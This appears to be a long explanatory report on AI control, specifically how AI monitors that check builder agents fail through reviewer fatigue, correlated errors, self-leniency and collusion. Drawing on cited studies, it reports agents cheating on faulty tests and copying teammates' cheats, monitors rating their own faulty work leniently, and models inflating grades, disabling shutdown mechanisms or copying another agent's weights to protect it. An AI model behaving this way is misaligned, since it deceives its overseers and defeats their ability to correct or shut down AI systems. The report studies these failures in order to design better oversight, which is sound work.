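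### The people who read the alarms

In a system like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, people eventually review the alarms. If each review takes ten minutes, the 5,465 alarms in the example would occupy one full-time reviewer for about 23 weeks, and more than nine in ten would be false.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight wears away the skills it requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases when the machine needs help. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to agree with it, and a monitor's written verdict could easily have that effect on a reviewer.

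If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and a developer trains the builder on their approvals, the builder learns to write smooth explanations. Mitchell and colleagues describe the human rater as the part of the reward system that a model can exploit.

Reid and colleagues wrote a position paper that draws on other people's research, much of it about users who approve the actions of their own agents. Specialists who investigate alarms may do better. But Reid and colleagues expect similar problems wherever agents produce more than people can review, a condition they call oversight saturation. They warn that it can begin long before any failure reveals it.

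Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to counter this:

- Reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's.
- Managers rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Nobody reviews work whose approval would benefit them.
- The company plants known errors and checks whether reviewers find them.

Companies can also use planted errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate, which they often don't know. A reviewer who confirms 14 of 20 planted cases has a catch rate of about 70%. Combined with a monitor that catches 98%, the whole system catches 0.98 × 0.70, or about 69%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could turn the results into performance targets.

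Reviewer fatigue also affects where a company should set its alarm threshold. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with every case and finds that sending people more cases can make a system less safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that the payment company raises its threshold so that the monitor catches 80% of misconduct and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs. Reviewers now get 898 alarms, 400 of them for real misconduct. If they recognise 95% of the real cases, they stop 380. At the old threshold they get 5,465 alarms, 490 of them for real misconduct, and would have to recognise 78% of the real cases to stop as many. The paper didn't observe people at work, so it doesn't show how quickly real reviewers tire.

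### Watching many agents at once

Builder agents increasingly work in groups, and checking each agent separately makes false alarms accumulate. If 20 agents share a harmless job, and a monitor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each agent's transcript, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Checking each agent separately can also miss harm that no single agent commits. An orchestrator might ask one builder to add an override to the fraud check, a second to write a refund page that uses the override, and a third to stop logging it. Each request could be legitimate on its own. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that a monitor should read the combined record in such cases, and that the orchestrator's transcript is the natural place to look because it contains every request. This works only if one company controls all the agents.

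Most experiments with live monitoring of this kind concern ordinary failures, not misconduct. *AgentForesight* (2026) presents an auditor that follows a group of agents as they work and tries to raise an alarm at the step where the job goes wrong. Of its 125 alarms, 50 came at exactly that step and 44 came one turn later. An alarm that comes one turn late can still stop agents from building on a mistake, but it can't prevent a mistake that does immediate harm, such as sending 50,000 refunds.

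The monitor's false alarm rate depended heavily on how it was trained. A small model trained only to reproduce correct verdicts raised false alarms on 37.9% of the runs that were going well. With a two-stage training method and the same labelled examples, the rate was 2.4%.

A false alarm during a run can do little harm. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested AI supervisors that could intervene while another agent worked. GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8 of 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, with almost no effect on the results. The other supervisors rarely intervened without cause. Wrongly halting a payment would do more harm.

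In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) ran 720 rounds of a cooperative cooking game with teams of four AI players, into which they introduced misaligned agents that deliberately misbehaved in one of three ways. Some said one thing in the team chat and did another, some took over their teammates' roles, and some disrupted the team's overall progress. There was no separate monitor, so the other players had to notice the problem, correct it and avoid overreacting.

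Teams coped better when a single message identified both who was causing the trouble and what that player was doing wrong; noticing the trouble was not enough. Heo and colleagues suggest making agents more sensitive to particular kinds of misbehaviour rather than more suspicious in general. For the payment company, an alarm that names the builder and the disabled fraud check would be more useful than a high score for the whole refund project.

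## Do monitors miss the same things that builders get wrong?

Suppose the payment company's rules say that a refund must return the full amount paid. If a customer paid partly with a gift card, the company wants that part to go back onto the card. The builder thinks the rule means the whole sum should go to the customer's bank account. The monitor reads the rule the same way, so it approves the code. It will probably miss this error every time, even though it may catch nine in ten errors elsewhere.

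The central objection to relying on monitors is correlated failure, in which monitors would miss the same things that builders get wrong. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that supervising models are similar enough to the agents they watch to inherit their biases. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiment, but the objection matters for every proposal that combines several checks. Krier's comparison with redundant disks and the four layers in *Distributional AGI Safety* both depend on failures being largely unrelated.

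### When the same tasks are hard for both

Some tasks are harder than others, so let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the builder makes an error on task *x*, and *m*(*x*) the chance that the monitor would miss an error on that task. If these two failures are independent on any given task, the chance that task *x* ends in an undetected error is *b*(*x*) × *m*(*x*).

To find the share of all tasks that end this way, take the average, written E. The covariance of *b* and *m* measures whether they tend to be high on the same tasks:

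Cov(*b*, *m*) = E[(*b* − E[*b*])(*m* − E[*m*])] = E[*bm*] − E[*b*]E[*m*].

Rearranging gives

E[*bm*] = E[*b*]E[*m*] + Cov(*b*, *m*).

The first term is the estimate a company gets by multiplying the two average rates, and the covariance corrects it. The covariance is positive if the builder's hard tasks are also hard for the monitor, zero if there is no relation, and negative if the monitor does best where the builder does worst.

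In every row of this table, the builder errs on 10% of tasks on average and the monitor misses 10% of errors on average.

| How difficulty varies | Tasks with an undetected error | Share of the builder's errors that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| No relation between the two | 1% | 10% |
| Half the tasks at 2% for both, half at 18% for both | 1.64% | 16.4% |
| Nine tenths of tasks at 1% for both, one tenth at 91% for both | 8.29% | 82.9% |
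| Half at 2% for the builder and 18% for the monitor, half the other way round | 0.36% | 3.6% |

For the third row, the sum is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.0829. Nearly all the undetected errors come from the one task in ten on which both agents usually fail.

If the company tested its monitor by planting errors evenly across all tasks, it would measure a 10% miss rate in every row. But the builder's errors are not spread evenly, and in the third row the monitor misses 82.9% of them. If the company tolerates 2 bad merges per 100 changes, the builder could submit 20 bad changes per 100 at a 10% miss rate, but only 2.4 at an 82.9% miss rate. The company therefore has to measure the miss rate on the errors its own builder makes.

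Even this may be too optimistic if the company estimates *m*(*x*) from planted errors. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a sincere but mistaken explanation misled every model, and planted errors usually come without that kind of explanation.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The formula comes from research on software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Engineers protect a system against worn-out hardware by adding a spare part, but a copy of a program has the same bugs as the original. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to one another, and the system compares the results. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate, said the approach's "fundamental conjecture" was that independent work would produce the desired reliability. He also suggested that combining programs nobody had fully tested might cut costs and make the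 system more reliable.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, showed why separating the teams is not enough. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so seeing one program fail makes it more likely that the input was a hard one and that the other program will fail too. In their model both programs come from the same pool of possible programs, so each has the same chance θ(*x*) of failing on input *x*. The covariance then becomes a variance:

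E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Two programs will fail together more often than independence predicts unless all inputs are equally hard, because any variation in difficulty gives a positive variance. In a made-up example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Independence would predict that two programs fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but the model gives 0.37%, more than a hundred times as many.

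*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) allowed the teams to use different methods. Each method has its own hard inputs, so the extra term is again a covariance and can be negative, as in the last row of the table. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also warn that if one method produces many more errors overall, a mixed pair may do worse than two programs written with the better method.

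*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately at two universities, ran each on a million inputs, and compared the results with those of a reference program. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) notes that the versions were individually extremely reliable. But more than one version failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

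People have disagreed ever since about what this shows. Many, especially in the United States, cited the experiment as a reason not to use diverse software at all. Littlewood and colleagues think this goes too far. Knight and Leveson also calculated that if three versions voted, the average group would be about ten times as reliable as the average single version. But some groups were worse than some single versions, so a particular group isn't guaranteed to be more reliable than a single version. Such experiments also may not represent industry well, since those with enough versions for statistical analysis often used students and small programs.

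Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Anderson and colleagues that is closer to the case of a builder and a monitor. One program did the work and a separate test checked its result. If the result failed the test, the system went back and ran a second program instead. This prevented about 70% of the failures that the main program would have caused, which is a large benefit but far less than would be expected if failures were independent.

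Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted conversation between software and system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. A company faces the same trade-off when it hides the builder's instructions from the monitor. The monitor can't adopt the builder's misunderstanding, but it also can't see that an engineer gave permission to turn off the fraud check.

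### Do language models make the same mistakes?

People have begun to experiment with N-version programming again now that AI has made writing code cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Whether N-version programming and monitors work depends on how much language models differ from one another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions have more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

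Two models from the same developer agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when Kim and colleagues held the developer constant. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Using models from different vendors therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

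These percentages describe how similar two models' wrong answers are when both are wrong. They differ from the covariance in the formula because they don't measure how often both are wrong. The similarity matters most for a monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the builder's, because a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because the grading model marked correct answers wrong wherever its own answers were wrong.

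Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them by chance, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Raw agreement therefore makes good models look alike even when their mistakes are unrelated. The correction is

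κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A value of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance.

Their version, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option in a question and adds up the results. Two models that choose different wrong answers therefore count as disagreeing, but two that are almost undecided between the same options count as similar even if they pick different ones.

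Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this reflects real differences in accuracy, but with accuracy held constant the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the judges shared the mistakes or favoured answers like their own.

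The most worrying result comes from Goel and colleagues, who sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

The mistakes of builders and monitors can become more similar without more errors going undetected, because capable models make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a builder and monitor each err on half of all cases and κ is 0.2. Both err on 0.5² + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 30% of cases. If a later pair each err on only 5% of cases but κ has risen to 0.6, both err on 0.05² + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 3.1% of cases. That is about a tenth as many undetected errors, but the improvement comes from the better builder, since the monitor misses about 60% of the builder's errors in both cases.

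All of these models are now old, and they answered exam-style questions. More recently, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested agents on 18,000 missions in which one agent did part of a job and handed it to another. Each agent had to follow a set of rules, and ordinary software, not a model, checked whether it had. When both agents ran on the same Mistral model, both failed on 36.3% of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6%. When at least one agent failed, both did 90% of the time.

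Giving one agent a different model weakened this link. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no further measurable difference, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the developer matters less than one might expect. The second agent in these missions had its own work to do and was not looking for the first agent's errors, so the 90% is not a monitor's miss rate. The figure also comes from a fairly small model.

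Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running on the same model, that started building a game together. Eighteen of them created a code branch with exactly the same name. Anthropic warns that when agents are this similar, a bad decision by one is likely to be repeated by many. It expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on the same model.

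There is still little direct evidence on builders paired with reviewers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that such pairs share blind spots, but it acknowledged in March that none of the studies it cited had measured the pairs' shared failures without some outside check.

### Adding more of the same

If one monitor misses too much, a company might add a second and a third. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how quickly this stops helping. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

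*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. Five judges were already worth almost 2. However many similar judges Kohli added, the total could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

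People disagree about many of these sentences too, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0, when the judges had to choose the better of two answers.

Adding monitors runs into the same limit as voting, even if the company acts on an alarm from any one of them. In the third row of the table above, one task in ten is very hard for both agents, and one monitor lets undetected errors through on 8.3% of tasks. Adding a second monitor that has trouble with the same tasks lowers that figure only to 7.5%, and a third lowers it to 6.9%. If failures were unrelated, the figure would fall from 1% to 0.1% to 0.01%.

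Suppose the second monitor also misses 10% of errors on average, but does equally well on hard and easy tasks. Undetected errors then fall from 8.3% to 0.83%, making this monitor about nine times as useful as the other candidate with the same average miss rate.

### Another developer's model

The most obvious way to get a different monitor is to use a different company's model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge. One model solved each problem and another accepted or rejected the answer. They measured the benefit as

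(share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

If the solver is right 70% of the time and 80% of the answers the checker accepts are right, checking has gained 10 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers by a different family of models. As models became better at solving problems, they became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

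Part of the explanation may be that newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from two older model families. Asking the same model to check its answer again would then mostly repeat a check that had already missed the error.

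Results for reviews of longer work are less clear. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. This fits Littlewood and colleagues' warning that a different method can still be a poor choice.

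Song's paper has a single author, and some of the records of Claude's reviews could not be verified. The errors were also planted, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude is especially likely to miss its own mistakes. Xiang and colleagues used the builder's own errors. Claude repaired a few more of Codex's failed programs than Codex did, but Codex repaired no more of Claude's than Claude did.

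In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three small online services and compared the builder's own tests with tests written by a separate AI verifier. A verifier that started without the builder's conversation caught significantly more faults than the builder's tests. A verifier from a different provider caught no more faults than that one. With only 46 faults, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, but it suggests that a company should first run its monitor without the builder's conversation and then test whether switching providers helps it catch more faults.

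### Different information

The useful difference in that experiment was what the verifier had seen. A verifier that reads the builder's reasoning can adopt the builder's misreading of the specification. Starting without that reasoning prevents this, but it doesn't prevent misreadings that come from the model itself.

The gain from a fresh start can be small. When Song had Claude review its work in a new session instead of the original one, a score combining catch rate and precision improved by only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Some of the difference between this result and Sion and April's may be because their verifier wrote new tests, while Song's reviewers only read the work and listed problems.

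Monitors can also make the same mistakes because they all rely on the same flawed evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three agents, running on different developers' models, that decided how real events had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. The actual vote was less accurate than that, and the correlation between two agents' errors was as high as 0.69. When several agents failed on the same question, it was usually because the web pages they had found were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

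*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) puts a formula to this problem. Suppose *n* agents read the same document and a system averages their estimates. Let *S* be the error variance that comes from the document itself, *R* the variance of one agent's reading errors and γ the correlation between different agents' reading errors. The variance of the average is

*S* + γ*R* + (1 − γ)*R*/*n*.

Adding readers shrinks only the last term. In the paper's data γ was about 0.72, so even an unlimited number of readers would leave about 72% of the variance from reading errors and all of the variance from the document. The paper presents this part of its analysis as exploratory, but adding readers leaves the variance from the document unchanged for any value of γ. If a builder's summary leaves out the disabled fraud check, ten monitors that read only the summary will all miss it, while a single monitor that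 reads the payment logs might catch it.

A company could therefore give one monitor the code, another the logs and a third the customer complaints, but it would have to make sure that a decisive fact known to one monitor isn't lost when they confer. Anthropic tested groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were spread among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Some agents never mentioned what only they knew, and others went along with the group once it had reached a consensus. Letting each monitor raise an alarm separately is safer than asking several of them to agree on a verdict.

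### A different kind of check

Aircraft carry instruments that measure speed or altitude in physically different ways, so a single cause is less likely to make them all wrong. The closest equivalent for code is to combine a reviewing model with mechanical checks such as tests.

Sion and April propose a strict order of work to keep the tests from repeating the builder's misunderstanding. The verifier first receives the specification and a list of the commands the program accepts, but not the code. It writes its tests, and nobody may change them afterwards. It then reads the code and adds tests for any weaknesses it finds. If a test fails, the builder learns which input went wrong but never sees the tests themselves, so it can't simply write code to pass them.

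The verifier can also misread the specification, and its test will then reject correct code. Sion and April found that this happened, though rarely. When the builder and verifier disagree, the specification itself may be ambiguous. For example, if the builder sends the whole refund to the bank and the verifier's test expects part of it on the gift card, a person has to decide what the rule means. But if both misread the rule in the same way, the test will pass. Checking code against the specification also can't reveal that the specification is wrong, so Sion and April want a person to approve in advance what the tests must show.

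Changing how a monitor searches can help even when the model stays the same. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model look for security flaws in open-source software in two ways. In the first, separate agents each searched an assigned part of the code, and together they found 21 flaws. In the second, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and built their own tools. They used about four times as much computation and found 266 flaws, but missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents had found. The counts alone don't show which method is better, because about half of the 266 flaws were outside the parts of the code assigned to the separate agents.

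Using different kinds of checks does not make their failures independent. Littlewood and colleagues point out that even instruments based on different physics may share design faults in the software that processes their readings. Similarly, a reviewing model and a set of tests can both overlook the gift card if nobody thought of it. A company that uses different checks has reason to expect fewer shared failures, but it still has to measure how many remain.

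### Training a monitor to make different mistakes

A developer might also train a monitor to notice what the builder overlooks. Some evidence suggests that differences between models are useful in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, the stronger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. But the researchers describe making one model less similar to another, without making it less capable, as an open problem.

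A monitor's misses can be unrelated to a builder's errors even if the monitor is useless. For example, a monitor that flags 90% of all changes at random misses 10% of errors on every task, so its misses have zero covariance with any builder's errors, but it also flags 90% of harmless changes. A developer that rewards disagreement therefore has to check that the disagreement is correct, which requires cases where somebody knows the right answer.

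CriticGPT's training data concentrated on bugs that were hard for an AI critic to find, which suggests a more practical approach. A company could collect its builder's errors that got past the monitor and came to light later, and train the monitor on them. This should lower *m*(*x*) on tasks where *b*(*x*) is high and so reduce the covariance, though McAleese and colleagues did not measure whether their training had this effect. The method also can't teach a monitor about errors that nobody has found, including those that the builder, the monitor and the engineers all overlook.

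## Would a monitor go easy on the builder, or side with it?

A monitor that shares the builder's misreading of the gift card rule won't notice the error. The payment company has a different problem if the monitor can tell that the builder switched off the fraud check but approves the change anyway. Leniency, the spread of bad conduct and collusion could each cause this, and each can occur without the others.

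A lenient monitor judges work too kindly because the work is its own or resembles its own. This can happen with only one agent, when a model checks what it has just written. Bad conduct spreads when an agent sees that others have cheated and does the same, even if it would have rejected the cheating as a reviewer. A colluding monitor may judge the work accurately but misreport it, possibly to help a builder from another company whose work looks nothing like its own.

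### Judging its own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on favouritism among AI judges. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) showed that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written, and linked this to a preference for that text. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, since models give higher marks to text they find predictable, and they usually find their own text predictable. This preference isn't necessarily unfair, because a strong model's own answer may be the best one. Tsui and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by comparing identical errors, which models corrected when they came from an outside source but not when they were in the models' own output.

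Khullar and colleagues applied the same idea to monitoring. They asked ten models to rate actions such as code patches and varied where the action appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user presented the patch in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In a second version, the patch appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In a third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

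When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it distinguished working ones from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when it rated them in response to a follow-up question and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply, so its chance of ranking a faulty patch above a working one rose from about 1% to 11%. Most of the drop in AUC came from faulty patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

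The effect was sometimes much larger. In one test with insecure code, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. If a monitor's miss rate rises fivefold, the payment company can tolerate only a fifth as many bad changes from its builder. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

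Telling a model who had written the patch made little difference to its ratings. The averages usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. Removing the builder's name from a file would therefore probably help little, but moving the work into a new conversation largely avoids the problem. Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably help.

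A company could easily overlook this leniency when testing its monitor. Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUC of 0.99 in all these formats when it rated GPT-5's patches, so a test on another model's code would not have revealed the leniency. Follow-up questions are also tempting because they can reuse computation from the builder's conversation and so need less of it.

The tasks were short and the models were from 2024 and 2025, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in long runs by current agents. Song's small and statistically insignificant gain from a new session suggests that the size of the effect varies. But a new conversation is easy to start, and the result gives a company good reason not to let a builder approve its own work at the end of a run.

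### When cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments (with plans fixed in advance) on 20,111 agents. Most of the agents used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass that test and told agents to stop and report it if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The record usually marked each piece as accepted or rejected, depending on whether it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

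These results for GPT-5.6 Luna come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates or shared record | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

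The last row shows that cheating can spread even when the reviewer isn't lenient. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The reviewer and workers ran on the same model, so the same model identified cheats when reviewing and sometimes copied them when building.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The cheat also gives them a method, since it is working code that passes a test no honest program can pass. The first explanation fits the large difference the labels made, and the second helps explain why some agents copied rejected cheats.

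Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random after the first round, so this gap may partly reflect other differences between the agents. The team experiments are better evidence of cause because they changed one feature of the record at a time.

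A monitor's misses therefore cost more when builders can see one another's work. Let *k* be the number of builders that see a cheat and *m* the monitor's miss rate. In Vaid's experiments, an accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating by about 90 percentage points over honest work alone, and a cheat that had been through the AI reviewer raised it by about 30. One cheat then leads to roughly

*k* × [0.9*m* + 0.3(1 − *m*)]

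further cheats. With six builders and a 20% miss rate, that is 2.5. Even a perfect monitor would bring it down only to 1.8, because builders would still see the rejected cheats. If the company hid rejected work, and this removed its influence completely, the figure would be 1.1 at a 20% miss rate and 0.5 at 10%. This is only a rough guide, since it assumes that every builder has a task on which the cheat works. Vaid has not tested whether hiding rejected cheats stops the spread.

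The experiments tested workers, not monitors that had seen accepted cheats. But a monitor with access to the builders' shared record would see the same apparent permission, and might start treating a forbidden shortcut as normal practice. In a related case, METR observed that agents it used to analyse transcripts sometimes adopted the builder's view. The payment company can reduce this risk by starting each review in a new conversation with the company's rules and the evidence for the change being reviewed. If the monitor needs the team's history, the company can tell it that an earlier approval doesn't prove a shortcut was allowed.

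Switching to a fresh agent reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

A monitor may still need to send messages into the builders' workspace. When a record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning. That fell to 12 after one honest teammate's warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated despite the warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. A monitor that warns builders before the merge should therefore be more useful than one that objects afterwards, though the warnings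 in these experiments came from teammates, not monitors.

The builder's own alignment also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### Protecting another model

Leniency and imitation do not require a monitor to care what happens to the builder. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would protect another model from being shut down when nobody had asked them to.

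*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same researchers, describes the procedure. The tested model works for a fictional company and reads a memory file about its past dealings with another agent. In the friendliest version, the two have played 47 rounds of games that reward cooperation, and the file gives the other agent a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. The model then has to grade 20 of that agent's answers. Company policy is to shut down any agent that scores below a threshold, and an honest score would be below it.

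The researchers measured how much more often the model raised the mark above the threshold when the policy mentioned shutdown than when it did not. Subtracting the second rate removes the effect of ordinary leniency, which would raise marks in both cases. Other versions of the test gave the model a chance to disable the shutdown setting or to copy the other agent's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a safe server.

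All eight models protected the other agent in some way, and rates reached 99% in some conditions. Protection was stronger for cooperative agents, but it also occurred when the memory file described an uncooperative one. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly agent in 99.7% of trials.

That figure is less certain than the general finding. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found results in the same direction in most scenarios. But its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran that model. The replication's rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the original.

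The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, though a falsified report would still be a problem for the company relying on the monitor. The original researchers use "peer-preservation" only to describe behaviour, without claiming genuine intent, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026).

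The models sometimes protected the other agent openly. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task and called the shutdown unethical. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the date on the other agent's weights so that they qualified for transfer, copied them, and described all this in its final report, citing the high trust score. A second monitor or a person could have caught that by reading the report. Inflated marks are harder to notice because the false verdict may be all that anyone sees.

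These experiments show a monitor taking the builder's side, but not full collusion, since the protected agent did nothing. They also suggest that, as a precaution, the payment company could ask its monitor only whether the refund code follows the rules, without telling it that a bad verdict will lead to the builder's replacement or giving it a history of friendly cooperation with that builder. A model might still guess the consequences, but the experiments stated them.

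### What collusion would require

Drexler argued in a 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, that AI systems need certain conditions to collude, which designers can deny them. To collude on the refund page, the builder and monitor would need compatible aims, a way to settle on the same plan, and enough confidence that the other would keep to it. The scheme in Drexler's 2019 report interferes with all three by using systems with different knowledge and objectives, and by controlling what each receives and remembers.

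Krier proposes more specific restrictions on communication. A randomly assigned critic could review any message between agents and pass it on through a one-way channel. Where agents need to exchange very little, software could limit messages to yes or no, or to a code that the software can check against the original data. Some agents could also start every task without memories, so they couldn't build a relationship.

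Critics argue that a sufficiently intelligent builder would persuade or recruit its monitor. Krier compares this to assuming that a fast enough car can get past a speed bump by accelerating. Persuasion requires an exchange of information, and designers can restrict that exchange no matter how intelligent the builder is. Krier acknowledges that this does not fully solve collusion and that designers must also account for messages hidden in ordinary text.

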